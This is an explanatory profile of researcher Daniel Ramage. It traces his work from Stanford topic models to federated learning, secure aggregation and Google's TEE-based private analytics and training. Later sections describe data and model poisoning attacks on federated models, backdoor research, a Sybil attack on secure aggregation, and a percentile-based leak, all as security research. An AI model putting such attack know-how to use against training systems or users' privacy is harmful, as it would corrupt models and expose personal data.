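# Daniel Ramage: from topic models at Stanford to privacy research at Google

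## Who is Daniel Ramage, and what did he work on before Google?

Daniel Ramage is a computer scientist at Google who works on privacy in machine learning. He co-wrote the paper that introduced federated learning, a way to train one model on data that stays spread across many phones or organisations. Before he joined Google, he studied topic models, which are statistical models of the words that tend to occur together in large collections of text.

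Ramage earned undergraduate degrees in computer science and mathematics at MIT and worked on data mining at IBM's research lab in Zurich. He then went to Stanford for a doctorate in the Natural Language Processing Group under Christopher Manning, and spent the autumn of 2009 at Microsoft Research with Susan Dumais, a specialist in information retrieval. This outline comes from his Stanford page, *Daniel Ramage*, where he describes himself as a research scientist at Google "as of December 2011". He has been at Google since 2011 according to his Google Research profile, *Daniel Ramage*, as well.

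It is slightly unclear when Ramage finished his doctorate. Stanford's library dates his thesis, *Studying people, organizations, and the web with statistical text models*, to 2011, but a footnote in Ramage, Manning and McFarland's *Mapping three decades of intellectual change in academia* gives 2012 as the end of his PhD. Lagzdin and Ramage's post *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, published on 30 October 2025, lists him as "Research Director, Google Research". Neither that post nor his Google profile gives the date of his promotion.

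### Terms from the later work

His research at Google relies on a few technical ideas, starting with the gradient. A machine-learning model contains a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, and training changes them so that the model's errors shrink. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight. Each slope is the rate at which the error would rise if that weight went up slightly. A training program therefore moves every weight a small step against its slope:

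new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

In federated learning, each phone uses its own data to compute a change to the model and sends only that change, called a model update, to a server. An update may be a single gradient or the total change from many training steps. Because an update depends on the phone's raw data, it can leak some of that data.

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any published result can leak about one person. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's data. Let M be a procedure with some randomness in it that turns a dataset into a published result, and let S be any set of possible results. M satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε (epsilon) if, for every such pair of datasets and every S,

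Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

D and D′ can swap places, so the limit works in both directions. At ε = 1 the multiplier is e, about 2.72. If a result has a 10% chance of appearing without my neighbour's data, its chance of appearing with that data can be at most 27% and no less than about 3.7%. An observer who starts out 50% sure that the neighbour is in the dataset can end up at most 73% sure. To publish a count under this limit, an analyst usually adds random noise about as large as one person's possible contribution divided by ε, so a smaller ε means noisier figures and stronger protection. Privacy loss also adds up, since two releases at ε = 1 from the same data can amount to ε = 2. Many working systems add a second small number, δ, to the right-hand side of the inequality to allow for rare failures. Lagzdin and Ramage used ε = 1 for a chart of the topics people talk about in Google's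 Recorder app.

That limit applies to a computation's output, while a trusted execution environment (TEE) protects its input. A TEE is an isolated area of a computer whose contents the hardware hides even from the machine's operator. The hardware can also sign a statement of exactly which code it is running, and a phone can check that statement before it lets anyone decrypt its data. The protection can be no better than the hardware, and Lagzdin and Ramage qualify their claims as "subject to known weaknesses in current-generation TEEs".

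### From word relatedness to topic models

Ramage's earliest Stanford papers in the ACL Anthology's list, *Daniel Ramage*, are about the meaning of words and sentences. In 2007, he and Thad Hughes wrote a paper on using random walks on a graph to measure how closely two words are related. The program starts at a word, hops at random along links to related words and meanings, and records where it tends to end up. Two words are closely related if walks from each end up in much the same places. Later papers applied random walks to whole passages and to the links of Wikipedia.

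His main subject became the topic model. The standard one was latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan published in 2003. LDA starts from a deliberately simple story about how documents arise. Each topic is a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary, so that a genetics topic gives "genome" a high probability and "sonnet" a very low one. Each document has its own mixture of topics, say 70% genetics and 30% statistics. For every word, the imaginary writer picks a topic at random in those proportions and then picks a word at random from that topic. (The Dirichlet distribution, after which the method takes its name, is the assumed source of the mixtures.)

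Nobody writes like this, and the story ignores word order, but it is useful because a program can work backwards from the documents to the topics. The program first assigns every word to a random topic. It then goes through the words repeatedly, reassigning each one at random but favouring topics in which that word is common across the collection and topics already common in that document. After enough rounds, words that often appear in the same documents settle into the same topics.

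The resulting topics have no names, so an analyst has to decide what each one is about from its top words. The analyst also has to choose the number of topics beforehand. When Ramage and colleagues tried such models on doctoral dissertations, they found the topics appealing to read, but the topics did not match academic fields or indicate how many topics there should be.

### Labeled LDA

People have already labeled a great deal of text. Users of the bookmarking site del.icio.us, for example, tagged the web pages they saved. A page often had several tags, and nothing on it showed which words belonged with which tag. Ramage, David Hall, Ramesh Nallapati and Manning called this the credit attribution problem, and in 2009 they proposed Labeled LDA to solve it. The model has exactly one topic for each label, so every topic comes with a name, and a document can draw only on the topics of its own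 labels.

Suppose a page has the tags "photography" and "travel", and that the program currently assigns 60% of its words to photography and 40% to travel. For each word, the program multiplies the word's probability under a tag by that tag's share of the page, and then compares the two products. With invented probabilities, the sums come out like this:

| Word | Probability under "photography" | Probability under "travel" | Credit to "photography" | Credit to "travel" |
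| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| lens | 0.0200 | 0.0005 | 98% | 2% |
| flight | 0.0001 | 0.0150 | 1% | 99% |
| light | 0.0100 | 0.0040 | 79% | 21% |

The word "light" could belong to either photography or travel, because photographers write about light and travellers write about packing light. On a page that was 80% travel, the word would be assigned to travel 62% of the time. It would never be assigned to a third tag, such as "cooking", however often cooks write "light", because nobody gave the page that tag.

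The method has to estimate each tag's word probabilities from the whole collection, because a single page with two tags isn't enough to tell which words go with which tag. Across thousands of pages, "travel" also appears with "food" and "photography" with "design", so the method can tell their words apart. It could not do this for two tags that always appeared together.

The 2009 paper tested this division of credit on pages from del.icio.us. Given a page and one of its tags, a program had to extract the passage that best matched the tag. Human judges preferred the passages from Labeled LDA by more than three to one over those from a support vector machine, a standard classifier that learns a boundary between pages with a tag and pages without it. When the task was to predict a document's labels, Labeled LDA was only competitive with a classifier designed for that task. This difference is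 plausible because a classifier can predict a tag well from a few telltale words without accounting for the rest of the page.

### Hidden topics inside a label

Labeled LDA is rigid in two ways. It assigns every word on a page to one of the page's labels, so if the only tag is "travel", all the words go under "travel", including the boilerplate at the foot of the page. It also allows only one topic per label, although a label like "computer science" covers both database design and the theory of algorithms.

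Ramage, Manning and Dumais (2011), in *Partially Labeled Topic Models for Interpretable Text Mining*, relaxed both restrictions. Their Partially Labeled Dirichlet Allocation (PLDA) gives each label several hidden topics of its own, and adds topics that belong to no label and are open to every document. When the program revisits a word t in document d, the probability that it assigns the word to topic k of label j is

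P(j, k) ∝ (n_jkt + η) / (n_jk + Vη) × (n_djk + α)

if the document has label j, and zero if it does not. Here n_jkt is the number of times word t currently sits in that topic across the collection, n_jk is the number of words of any kind in the topic, and n_djk is the number of words in this document that belong to it. All three counts leave out the word under review. V is the size of the vocabulary, and η and α are small constants that keep unseen combinations from having zero probability. The fraction measures how well the word fits the topic, and the last factor how well the topic fits the document. With one topic per label and no shared topics, this is Labeled LDA again.

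Using tags from del.icio.us, Ramage and colleagues found that the new models matched human ratings of relatedness more closely than several strong baselines did. Their evidence that the topics were easier to interpret was qualitative and came from case studies of tagged pages and dissertation abstracts.

### The Mimir Project

Much of the thesis work was part of the Mimir Project, a Stanford study of what drives change in science. In *The Mimir Project*, Stanford's Institute for Research in the Social Sciences (IRiSS) describes questions such as whether interdisciplinary centres speed up research or whether the fields they join were already converging. The team had special access to data about Stanford and its $4.3 billion funding drive, which began in 1998 and aimed partly to strengthen such centres.

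Ramage and Jason Chuang built the *Stanford Dissertation Browser*, a visual map of the university's dissertation abstracts from 1993 to 2008. Ramage supplied the topic models and Chuang the visualisation. They used a version of Labeled LDA with departments as the labels, so a thesis might come out as 60% computer science and 20% physics. When a user clicked on a department, the others moved closer or further away according to how much of their vocabulary that department's theses used. This measure was not always symmetrical, since economics theses at Stanford used more words from political science than the other way round. The visualisation also let Ramage and Chuang check the model by trying out variants and seeing whether the picture matched what they knew of the university. They warned that the results for departments with few theses were noisy.

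Ramage and colleagues then applied the approach to 1.05 million dissertation abstracts filed at 157 American universities between 1980 and 2010. They grouped 268 subject codes into 69 fields and gave PLDA 12 hidden topics per field plus one shared background topic. Within computer science, the model separated out recognisable specialities such as databases, programming languages, algorithms, machine learning and networks. Once it had learned each field's vocabulary, they lifted the restriction on labels so that every abstract could draw words from any field. They measured borrowing by the share of words that the model now assigned to a different field.

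They scored each field by counting the other fields that borrowed significantly more from it than it borrowed from them, then subtracting the number for which the reverse was true. Computer science scored 55, philosophy and statistics 54 each, mathematics 32, and classics −23. The biological sciences grew from roughly 2,000 dissertations a year in the 1980s to more than 6,500 in the 2000s but still averaged −13, which suggests that a field can grow a great deal without other fields borrowing much of its language.

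The model measures resemblance, which doesn't necessarily indicate borrowing. If a geneticist writes "algorithm", the model may count the word as computer science even if the geneticist picked it up from another geneticist. Ramage and his colleagues got consistent results with anywhere from 8 to 16 topics per label, but such checks can't establish who learned a word from whom. They say that their methods describe what happened and leave questions of cause open.

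### Twitter, the Toolbox and the thesis

The work with Dumais at Microsoft led to a study of Twitter. In *Characterizing Microblogs with Topic Models*, Ramage, Dumais and Liebling (2010) used a scalable version of Labeled LDA to describe posts along four dimensions: substance (events, ideas and things), status (personal updates), social (language addressed to other people) and style (how someone writes). They used the resulting profiles of users and posts in two tasks related to how people find and read information on the site.

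Ramage also wanted people outside computer science to be able to use these models. *Topic Modeling for the Social Sciences*, a 2009 workshop paper that grew out of work with researchers at Stanford's school of education, identifies two obstacles. The first, accessibility, is the technical difficulty of processing text and fitting a model. The second is trust, because researchers need to be able to explore and validate a model before they base a hypothesis on it. Ramage and Rosen's *Stanford Topic Modeling Toolbox* (2009) addressed both. It read text from a spreadsheet file, filtered out words too common or too rare to be informative, trained LDA or Labeled LDA, and wrote out tables that users could open in Excel, for example to plot a topic's use year by year. A short script controlled each step. The Stanford group no longer supports the software, which depends on an old version of the Scala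 programming language.

The thesis brings together the work on web pages, Twitter and universities. Manning was the principal adviser, with the linguist Dan Jurafsky and the sociologist Daniel McFarland. Ramage describes the four dimensions of Twitter language and reports that tags improve the high-level clustering of web pages. He also reports that interdisciplinary research "consistently uses language that looks like academia's future", meaning that the vocabulary of dissertations that cross fields resembles what academia in general uses later. The interdisciplinary work may not have caused the change, since both could reflect the same new methods or funding.

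He continued to work on topic models after leaving Stanford. *Differentiating language usage through topic models* (McFarland, Ramage and colleagues, 2013) lists his affiliation as Google and was published about two years after he moved there.

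## What was his part in inventing federated learning?

Ramage is one of six people named on the founding papers and patents of federated learning. Those documents don't show who had the idea first.

Little is public about Ramage's early years at Google. According to his Google profile, he has focused on "federated learning and privacy technologies" since 2011, but the first publication from that work appeared in November 2015. *Federated Optimization* (Konečný, McMahan and Ramage, 2015) described how to train a model on data that stays on people's phones. Jakub Konečný was a mathematician from the University of Edinburgh who did the work while at Google, and Brendan McMahan was a Google researcher.

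Most methods for training a model across many machines relied on each machine holding a large random sample of the data. A phone, however, holds few examples, which reflect its owner's habits, and some owners produce far more data than others. To simulate these conditions, Konečný and his co-authors took public posts by 10,000 people on a social network, treated each person as a phone, and tried to predict whether a post would get a comment. Two existing methods designed to reduce communication failed to converge, and a third was slower than plain gradient descent. Their own method came close to the best possible result in a few rounds, but they tested it only on a simple linear model and left neural networks for later.

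### Federated averaging

Three months later, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) extended the work to neural networks in *Federated Learning of Deep Networks using Model Averaging*. The paper named the technique after the "loose federation" of devices that does the training, and is better known by its 2017 publication title, *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Its main examples were keyboards and photo apps. Typing suited the technique because people type things on their phones that they would never want on a company's server, and because each word they type serves as the training label for predicting it from the words before.

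The method, federated averaging, works in rounds:

1. The server picks some phones at random and sends each of them the current model.
2. Each phone divides its examples into small batches and takes one gradient step per batch. It may go through all its data several times.
3. Each phone sends back its new weights and keeps the examples.
4. The server averages the weights, counting each phone in proportion to its number of examples. The result is the starting model for the next round.

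For any single weight w, the average is

w_new = Σ (n_k / n) × w_k

where w_k is the value that phone k sends back, n_k is the number of examples on that phone, and n is the total number of examples on all the phones in the round. Suppose that a weight starts at 0.50 and three phones train it on different amounts of data:

| Phone | Examples | Share of the total | Weight after training | Contribution to the average |
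| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100 | 10% | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| B | 300 | 30% | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| C | 600 | 60% | 0.40 | 0.24 |

The new weight is 0.54. A simple average would have been 0.67, because it would have given phone A as much influence as phone C, which has six times as much data.

If each phone took one step, using all its examples at once, the weighted average would be the same as one gradient step on the pooled data. McMahan and colleagues used this version as their baseline. It needs many rounds, and rounds are slow, because phones have limited upload speeds and their owners will usually accept training only while the phone is charging on Wi-Fi. Computation on the phone takes very little time by comparison, so they had each phone take many steps before sending anything back. With 600 examples, batches of 10 and five passes through the data, a phone takes 300 steps per round.

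It wasn't obvious that averaging models trained on different phones would work, since the average of two good neural networks can be a very bad one. Ramage and his colleagues saw this when they averaged two networks trained to recognise handwritten digits from different random starting points. When both networks started from the same point, the average was better than either. In federated averaging, all the phones in a round start from the same model.

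The experiments were simulations, in which each "client" stood for a phone. This is how many rounds the baseline and the best setting of federated averaging needed to reach the same accuracy:

| Task and target accuracy | How the data was divided | Baseline | Federated averaging | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits, 99% | At random | 626 | 18 | 35× |
| Handwritten digits, 99% | Mostly two digits per client | 483 | 173 | 2.8× |
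| Next character in Shakespeare, 54% | At random | 2,488 | 192 | 13× |
| Next character in Shakespeare, 54% | One speaking role per client | 3,906 | 41 | 95× |
| Next word in social media posts, 10.5% | By author | 820 | 35 | 23× |

The saving in communication rounds depended heavily on how the data was divided. When most clients had only two digits, some settings of federated averaging took more rounds than the baseline, in one case twice as many. The Shakespeare split is closer to real life, and there the uneven division helped. Ramage and his co-authors guessed that this was because a few roles have a lot of lines, which makes long local training worthwhile. Too many passes between averages, though, could make the Shakespeare model stall or get worse. A saving of 95× refers only to rounds of communication, not to computation.

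### The question of credit

The first version of the founding paper has four authors: McMahan, Eider Moore, Ramage and Blaise Agüera y Arcas. Seth Hampson joined them for the published version. Google applied for a patent on 17 February 2016, the same month as the first version. That patent, McMahan, Konečný and colleagues' *Systems and methods of distributed optimization* (2019), lists the four original authors and Konečný as inventors. A later Google patent with the same title (Agüera y Arcas, Konečný and colleagues, 2021) lists the same five.

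Google announced the technique to the public on 6 April 2017 in a blog post, *Federated Learning*, by McMahan and Ramage (2017). Only those two are in the byline. Agüera y Arcas is in the acknowledgements with two dozen others.

Yet Agüera y Arcas "invented Federated Learning", according to Google Research's undated biography, *Blaise Aguera y Arcas*. The Santa Fe Institute's *Blaise Agüera y Arcas* makes the claim in almost the same words, so the two probably come from one text and count as one piece of evidence. He may well have proposed the idea or led the group. He is the last author of the founding paper, a position that often goes to the senior member of a team. But neither biography mentions a co-inventor, and the patents list four. The patents deserve some weight because under US law an inventor must have helped conceive the claimed invention.

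Only McMahan and Ramage are named on all of the 2015 paper, the founding paper, both patents and the announcement. McMahan is listed first on the founding paper and the first patent. It is therefore fair to call Ramage a co-inventor, but no good evidence shows that he was the main one or which parts he contributed.

The group also built on other people's work. McMahan and colleagues single out a 2015 paper by Reza Shokri and Vitaly Shmatikov, who had already trained neural networks by having participants share some of their parameters but not their data. An averaging method very similar to federated averaging had existed since 2011 for simpler models and evenly spread data. The group's new contribution was making it work for neural networks and for the uneven data on real phones.

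### Secure aggregation

In their announcement, McMahan and Ramage wrote that federated learning allows for smarter models "all while ensuring privacy". They and their co-authors were more careful in the founding paper, where a footnote points out that an update can show exactly which words someone has typed. In some language models, each word in the vocabulary has its own weight, which changes only if the word occurs in the training data. A change in the weight for "chemotherapy" therefore shows that the phone's owner typed that word, even though the message never left the phone. Updates to other kinds of network are harder to read, but attacks on them are still possible.

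The server doesn't need to see any single update, however, because federated averaging uses only sums. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016), Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues designed a protocol that gives the server the sum but hides the individual updates. Ramage was one of the nine authors, and a fuller paper followed in 2017.

The protocol relies on masks that cancel out. Suppose Anna's phone has to report 12 and Ben's 30, and the arithmetic wraps round at 100, like a clock with 100 hours. The two phones agree on a random number that the server never sees, say 57. Anna's phone adds it and sends 69. Ben's phone subtracts it and gets −27, which wraps round to 73. The server adds 69 and 73 to get 142, which wraps round to 42, the correct total. The server can't work out Anna's number from the 69 alone, since it could have been anything from 0 to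 99. In a real round, every pair of phones has such a mask for every number in the update, and generates the whole mask from one short secret.

If Ben's phone loses its connection at the wrong moment, Anna's 57 stays in the total and ruins it. So each phone splits the secret behind its masks into encrypted pieces and gives one to every other phone. If enough phones hand over their pieces, the server can rebuild the secret and remove the stray masks. But the server might treat Ben's phone as disconnected, collect the pieces, and then receive his late message, which it could now unmask. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore added a second mask, which each phone chooses for itself and also splits into pieces. The other phones will release the pieces for either of Ben's masks, but not for both.

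The protocol still works if up to a third of the phones drop out. With 1,024 phones and about a million numbers in each update, each phone sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection.

Secure aggregation has two important limits. Phones can't contact each other directly, so their keys pass through the server, and a malicious server could impersonate one phone to another at that stage. Bonawitz and colleagues thought this more or less unavoidable, but suggested that outsiders could audit the small piece of code involved, or that it could run in a trusted execution environment. The server can also still learn things from the total, such as that someone in the group typed a rare word, and only differential privacy limits this.

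### The regulators' view

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, and Spain's data protection agency examined the remaining risks in *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025). They also see clear benefits, because less personal data is shared and, without a central store, a single breach is unlikely to expose everyone's data.

But they warn against assuming that the updates or the finished model are anonymous. Reconstructing training data from updates is difficult and works for only a fraction of the data. The difficulty depends on the system, so they want each organisation to assess its own case. The finished model needs assessing too, because an attacker can sometimes extract personal data from it or find out whether a particular record was in the training set.

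Keeping data apart also makes errors and bias harder to find, because an engineer can't compare one phone's data with another's. The regulators suggest safeguards such as secure aggregation, differential privacy and trusted execution environments, but warn that "no PET is a silver bullet" (a PET is a privacy-enhancing technology). Their paper is a technical briefing and doesn't commit the EDPS to a policy.

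### Gboard and the 2019 system

Google first tried federated learning in Gboard, its keyboard for Android phones. In the 2017 test, the phone recorded which of the keyboard's suggested searches its owner tapped, and used that history to improve the suggestions. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) described the full production system, and Ramage was one of its 14 authors.

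A phone connects to the server to take part only when it is idle, charging and on an unmetered network such as Wi-Fi. The server typically picks a few hundred of the phones available at a given moment, sometimes tens of thousands. It selects 30% more than it needs, because between 6% and 10% drop out and others are too slow. The selected phones download the model and a plan for the computation, train, and send back their updates. If enough updates arrive in time, the server changes the shared model. Otherwise it abandons the round. The server combines the updates in memory and never writes an individual update to disk, so there is no log of them for an intruder to steal.

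Secure aggregation was an optional part of this system. The server's work grows with the square of the number of phones, which in practice limited each secure sum to hundreds of phones. In larger rounds, the system divided the phones into groups, computed a secure sum for each group, then added the group sums without further protection.

By 2019, about 10 million phones were active in the system each day. Google had used it to train a model with 1.4 million parameters to predict the next word in Gboard. Training took 3,000 rounds over five days, on 600 million sentences from 1.5 million people. The model's first guess was right 16.4% of the time, compared with 13.0% for the older model, which used counts of short word sequences. It matched a similar neural network trained on Google's servers, and beat both that network and the older model in live tests with users. Training was about seven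 times slower than in a data centre, but Google had to use substitute text there because it didn't have what people actually typed. According to *Privacy and Federated Learning*, a 2021 tutorial by Kairouz, McMahan and Bonawitz, people tapped on the new model's suggestions 10% more often than on the old one's. Another federated model made emoji predictions 7% more accurate.

Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledged that the system left out phones with less than 2 GB of memory and people who rarely have access to an unmetered network, who are the majority in some countries. They hadn't seen this bias harm a model, and relied on live tests to detect any harm. Updates can also be larger than the data used to compute them, so for some models uploading the raw text would use less bandwidth.

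Ramage later helped to write *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024), which is blunter about this period. It says that the systems of 2017 to 2020 offered no formal anonymisation, and that a dishonest or compromised company could have analysed individual updates to learn about the people they came from.

### The dispute over poisoning

Phones take part in federated learning anonymously, which makes it hard to keep out people who want to sabotage, or "poison", the model. An attacker can put false examples on devices (data poisoning) or alter the updates they send (model poisoning). Bonawitz and colleagues used an Android feature that checks whether a phone and its app are genuine. They said this gave "some protection", but not against people who use large numbers of genuine phones to steer a model.

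In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), Virat Shejwalkar and Amir Houmansadr of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, with Peter Kairouz and Ramage of Google, disputed many researchers' belief that federated learning was easy to poison. They objected that the leading attack studies let the attacker control up to 25% of the devices. For Gboard, which has about a billion installations, that would be 250 million phones. They considered far smaller shares realistic, and tested those with existing attacks and stronger ones of their own.

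These were the model's accuracies when the server simply averaged the updates, with no defence at all:

| Test data | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of devices | Model poisoning, 0.01% of devices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

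Shejwalkar and colleagues call even the undefended system "highly robust". That fairly describes the data poisoning results but is generous for model poisoning, which lowered accuracy by ten percentage points on FEMNIST. In a system the size of Gboard, 0.01% of devices is 100,000 phones, which is a lot to take over but far fewer than 250 million. Shejwalkar and colleagues also say that plain averaging was the only method real applications used.

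Their case is stronger for systems with a simple defence. The server can, for example, shrink any update above a certain size, so that no single phone can pull the average far. With defences like this, attackers who controlled 1% of the devices lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in most tests. The researchers concluded that companies didn't need the elaborate, resource-intensive defences that others had proposed. But secure aggregation hides the size of each update from the server, so combining it with this defence takes extra machinery.

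The paper is about attacks that make a model worse in general. Its conclusions don't cover backdoors, which make the model fail only on particular inputs. Researchers have debated those separately, in papers such as *Can you really backdoor federated learning?* and *Attack of the tails: Yes, you really can backdoor federated learning*. *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2025) cites both of these and the 2021 paper.

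In their 2025 paper, the European regulators were less reassured than Shejwalkar and colleagues. They still treat poisoning as an open problem, partly because ordinary phone owners lack the skills and resources to secure their devices. They think the most promising defences are those that find and remove bad updates, which is more demanding than limiting the size of every update. How much defence a system needs depends largely on how many devices an attacker could control, and the low percentages in the 2021 paper rest on the judgement that taking over many phones is difficult and expensive.

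## How has he tried to make Google's privacy claims checkable?

Phone owners can't see what Google's servers do with their data. In the older system, they could opt out of training, and an expert could, with a lot of effort, inspect the software on a phone to see whether it used secure aggregation. But owners had no way to check the software on the servers, according to Daly, Xiao and colleagues' *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026). Ramage is the last of that paper's 12 authors, and much of his work since 2024 has gone into making the server software checkable.

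### Federated analytics

The gap affected more than model training. On 27 May 2020, Google announced federated analytics in Ramage and Mazzocchi's *Federated Analytics* (2020). The method computes statistics over data held on many phones without letting engineers see any one person's data. Google's engineers had first used it to test federated models. Phones downloaded a candidate model for Gboard, compared its predictions with what their owners had typed, and sent back only a score.

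Ramage and Stefano Mazzocchi, a Google software engineer, also described its use in Now Playing, a feature of Google's Pixel phones that recognises songs playing nearby. Each phone searches a database of songs that is the same for every phone in its region. To improve the databases, engineers needed to know which songs phones recognised most often. Several hundred phones at a time reported their figures through secure aggregation, so Google saw only the totals. The first round of improvements raised song recognition by 5% across all Pixel phones.

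### Why secure aggregation wasn't enough

Secure aggregation hides a phone's number only if the other phones in the group are real. A dishonest operator could put one real phone in a group with 299 simulated ones that all report zero, so the total would be the real phone's number. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack.

Differential privacy uses noise to hide any one user's contribution, and either the phones or the server can add it. If every phone adds enough to protect its user's data, the total becomes very inaccurate. If the server adds the noise once, the total is much more accurate, but users have to trust Google to do so. A compromise, in which each phone adds a little noise before secure aggregation, was still noticeably less accurate than adding it on the server. By 2024, Google had used the server approach to train more than 30 language models for Gboard, with ε between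 about 1 and 13.7.

These figures come from *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024), in which Daly and colleagues also list four privacy principles. The list grew out of a 2021 article that Ramage wrote with three colleagues:

- **Transparency and control:** users can see and decide what data a system uses, and for what purpose.
- **Data minimisation:** everyone involved has access to as little data as possible.
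- **Anonymisation:** published results reveal nothing unique to one person.
- **Verifiability:** users, outside auditors and the company itself can check the privacy claims.

Daly and colleagues compared typical systems from 2017–2020 with those from 2021–2024. They found progress on the first three principles but none on verifiability.

### How the 2024 design works

*Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, April 2024) proposed a solution based on trusted execution environments (TEEs). According to a footnote, Hubert Eichner and Ramage "conceived, coordinated, and edited this work", which is clearer evidence of Ramage's role than anything in the founding papers of federated learning. The following month, Ramage gave an invited talk called "Provably private learning on federated data" at a workshop in Vienna, according to the programme of ICLR (2024), a machine-learning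 conference. More than two years later, Google announced a training system with almost the same name as the talk.

At the centre of the design is a key service, which runs in a TEE and holds the keys to all the uploaded data. Google first used it in production to find new words for Gboard's dictionaries, as Van Overveldt and Ramage (2025) explained in *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*. Suppose that a phone in Jakarta has stored a slang word missing from its dictionary:

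1. The server sends the phone the key service's public key, signed evidence of the code that the key service is running, and an access policy. The policy lists the programs that may process the data, their privacy settings and how many times they may use the data.
2. The phone checks that the policy and the key service's software both appear in a public transparency log. Google therefore can't secretly give one phone a weaker policy than the rest.
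3. The phone encrypts the word with a new key, locks that key with the key service's public key, and attaches the policy in such a way that nobody can swap it for another. It then uploads the package.
4. Google stores the package but can't open it. When a program in another TEE requests the key, the key service compares the program's code with the policy and releases the key only if they match.
5. The program counts how often the word occurs across many phones, adds noise to the count, and drops the word if the result is below a threshold. Only the finished list leaves the TEE unencrypted.

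The limit on the number of uses is essential because each run adds new random noise, and anyone who averaged 100 runs would cut the noise to a tenth. Using the same noise every time wouldn't help, because an operator could run the count with and without a person's data, then subtract. The key service therefore keeps a record of past uses in the same memory as the keys. Restarting the service to wipe the record would also erase the keys, leaving the data unreadable.

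This system lets outsiders find out if Google writes a policy with weak privacy settings, but it doesn't prevent Google from writing one. Anyone can compile the published code and compare the result with the fingerprint in the log. This helps users only if somebody qualified does it. Van Overveldt and Ramage published instructions and invited outside researchers to try.

The software on the phone is harder to verify. Eichner and colleagues note that few phones have suitable TEEs and that the apps may be proprietary. They published the code that checks the key service and had phones record the evidence so that a researcher could repeat the check independently.

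### New words and voice recordings

Google's previous method for finding new words took weeks and often failed in languages with few users. The new one found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days. It also had a much stronger guarantee against a server that looks at individual messages. In the old method, ε was 10 per device per day, which means that one person's data could make a result about 22,000 times more likely. In the new one, ε is ln 3, or about 1.1, per device per week, which means a result could be 3 times more likely. The old method offered strong protection if the server never looked at individual messages, but users had to trust Google that it didn't.

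The second deployment was in Recorder, the voice-recording app on Pixel phones. Its developers wanted to know whether people were recording reminders, business meetings or something else, which they couldn't learn by counting taps. Phones whose owners had switched on a setting called "Improve for everyone" uploaded some of their transcripts in encrypted form. Google's Gemma 3 4B, a small language model running inside a TEE, sorted the transcripts into topics. The system then counted the topics and added noise. Lagzdin and Ramage say developers could also use a model in a TEE to grade the summaries that Recorder writes, without seeing the recordings.

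*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) gives the technical details. The model handles one upload at a time and resets completely before the next, so nothing from one person's transcript can affect how it sorts another's. Ramage is one of the paper's 11 authors, but not one of the four named as primary authors.

Cheu and colleagues give an example of how easily a system like this can leak. The amount of noise depends on how many categories a single upload can affect. The analyst can't see the data, so the system estimates a suitable limit on that number by taking the 83rd percentile of a random sample. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether Alice's upload falls only into the category "normal" or also into "embarrassing". The attacker mixes it with 82 fake uploads that fall into one category and 17 that fall into two. If the system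 sorts all 100 by their number of categories, the 83rd value matches Alice's, so the limit reveals which is true. To prevent this, Cheu and colleagues made the estimate itself differentially private.

Google also describes the guarantee inconsistently. Lagzdin and Ramage call the ε of 1 in their Recorder chart "user-level", but Cheu and colleagues say the system protects each upload separately. These descriptions agree only if each person uploads once in the period the chart covers. If someone uploaded five times, their total ε could be as high as 5. Cheu and colleagues warn that teams who want protection per person have to schedule uploads carefully, and they plan to have the system group uploads by person instead.

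### Training on Google's servers

*Toward provably private learning from federated data*, a Google Research post by Daly and Ramage with the same title as the paper, announced the new training system on 2 October 2026. Under this system, phones no longer train the model. Each phone encrypts its training examples and uploads them once, and TEEs on Google's servers do all the training. The training program is in the public log, although when it runs it can load settings and some private code for processing each user's data.

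One benefit of the new system is that many more phones can contribute. When Google trained a Japanese model for Gboard on the old system, 35.5 million phones were available at some point during the 38 days of training, but only 8.5 million contributed. Another 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received at least one but never finished any. The old system also favoured phones that were available often or when few others were. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them.

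It also needs less noise, because the server can choose when to use each upload. Privacy loss is lower when a training run uses each phone's data only a few times, at long intervals. For an English model, Google had 11.8 million uploads and used 6,500 per round, so it could go through about 1,800 rounds before using any of them again. In the old system, a phone could contribute again after six days. This is how the two systems compared on English models:

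| Measure | Old system | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most times one phone contributed in 5,000 rounds | 8 | 3 |
| Fewest rounds between one phone's contributions | 561 | 1,822 |
| Noise needed for the same level of privacy | 9.54 | 5.16 |
| Training time, models in the live test | 2 months | 3 weeks |
| Privacy loss (ρ), models in the live test | 0.641 | 0.215 |

The last row uses a variant of differential privacy that measures privacy loss by a number called ρ (rho). A standard formula converts it into ε:

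ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ))

With δ at 10⁻¹⁰, the value Google used for earlier Gboard models, ε falls from about 8.3 to about 4.7. The formula slightly overstates both figures, but a threefold reduction in ρ still reduces ε by less than half. An ε of 4.7 is a much weaker guarantee than the ε of ln 3 (about 1.1) for new words.

In the live test, with 3.5 million phones in each group, people typed about as fast with the new model as with the old one and changed about as many of its suggestions. Daly and colleagues write in their abstract that the new system also makes models more accurate, but this test shows only that Google could strengthen privacy without making typing worse. They tried just one configuration per model, so further tuning might improve the results.

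### Raw data leaves the phone

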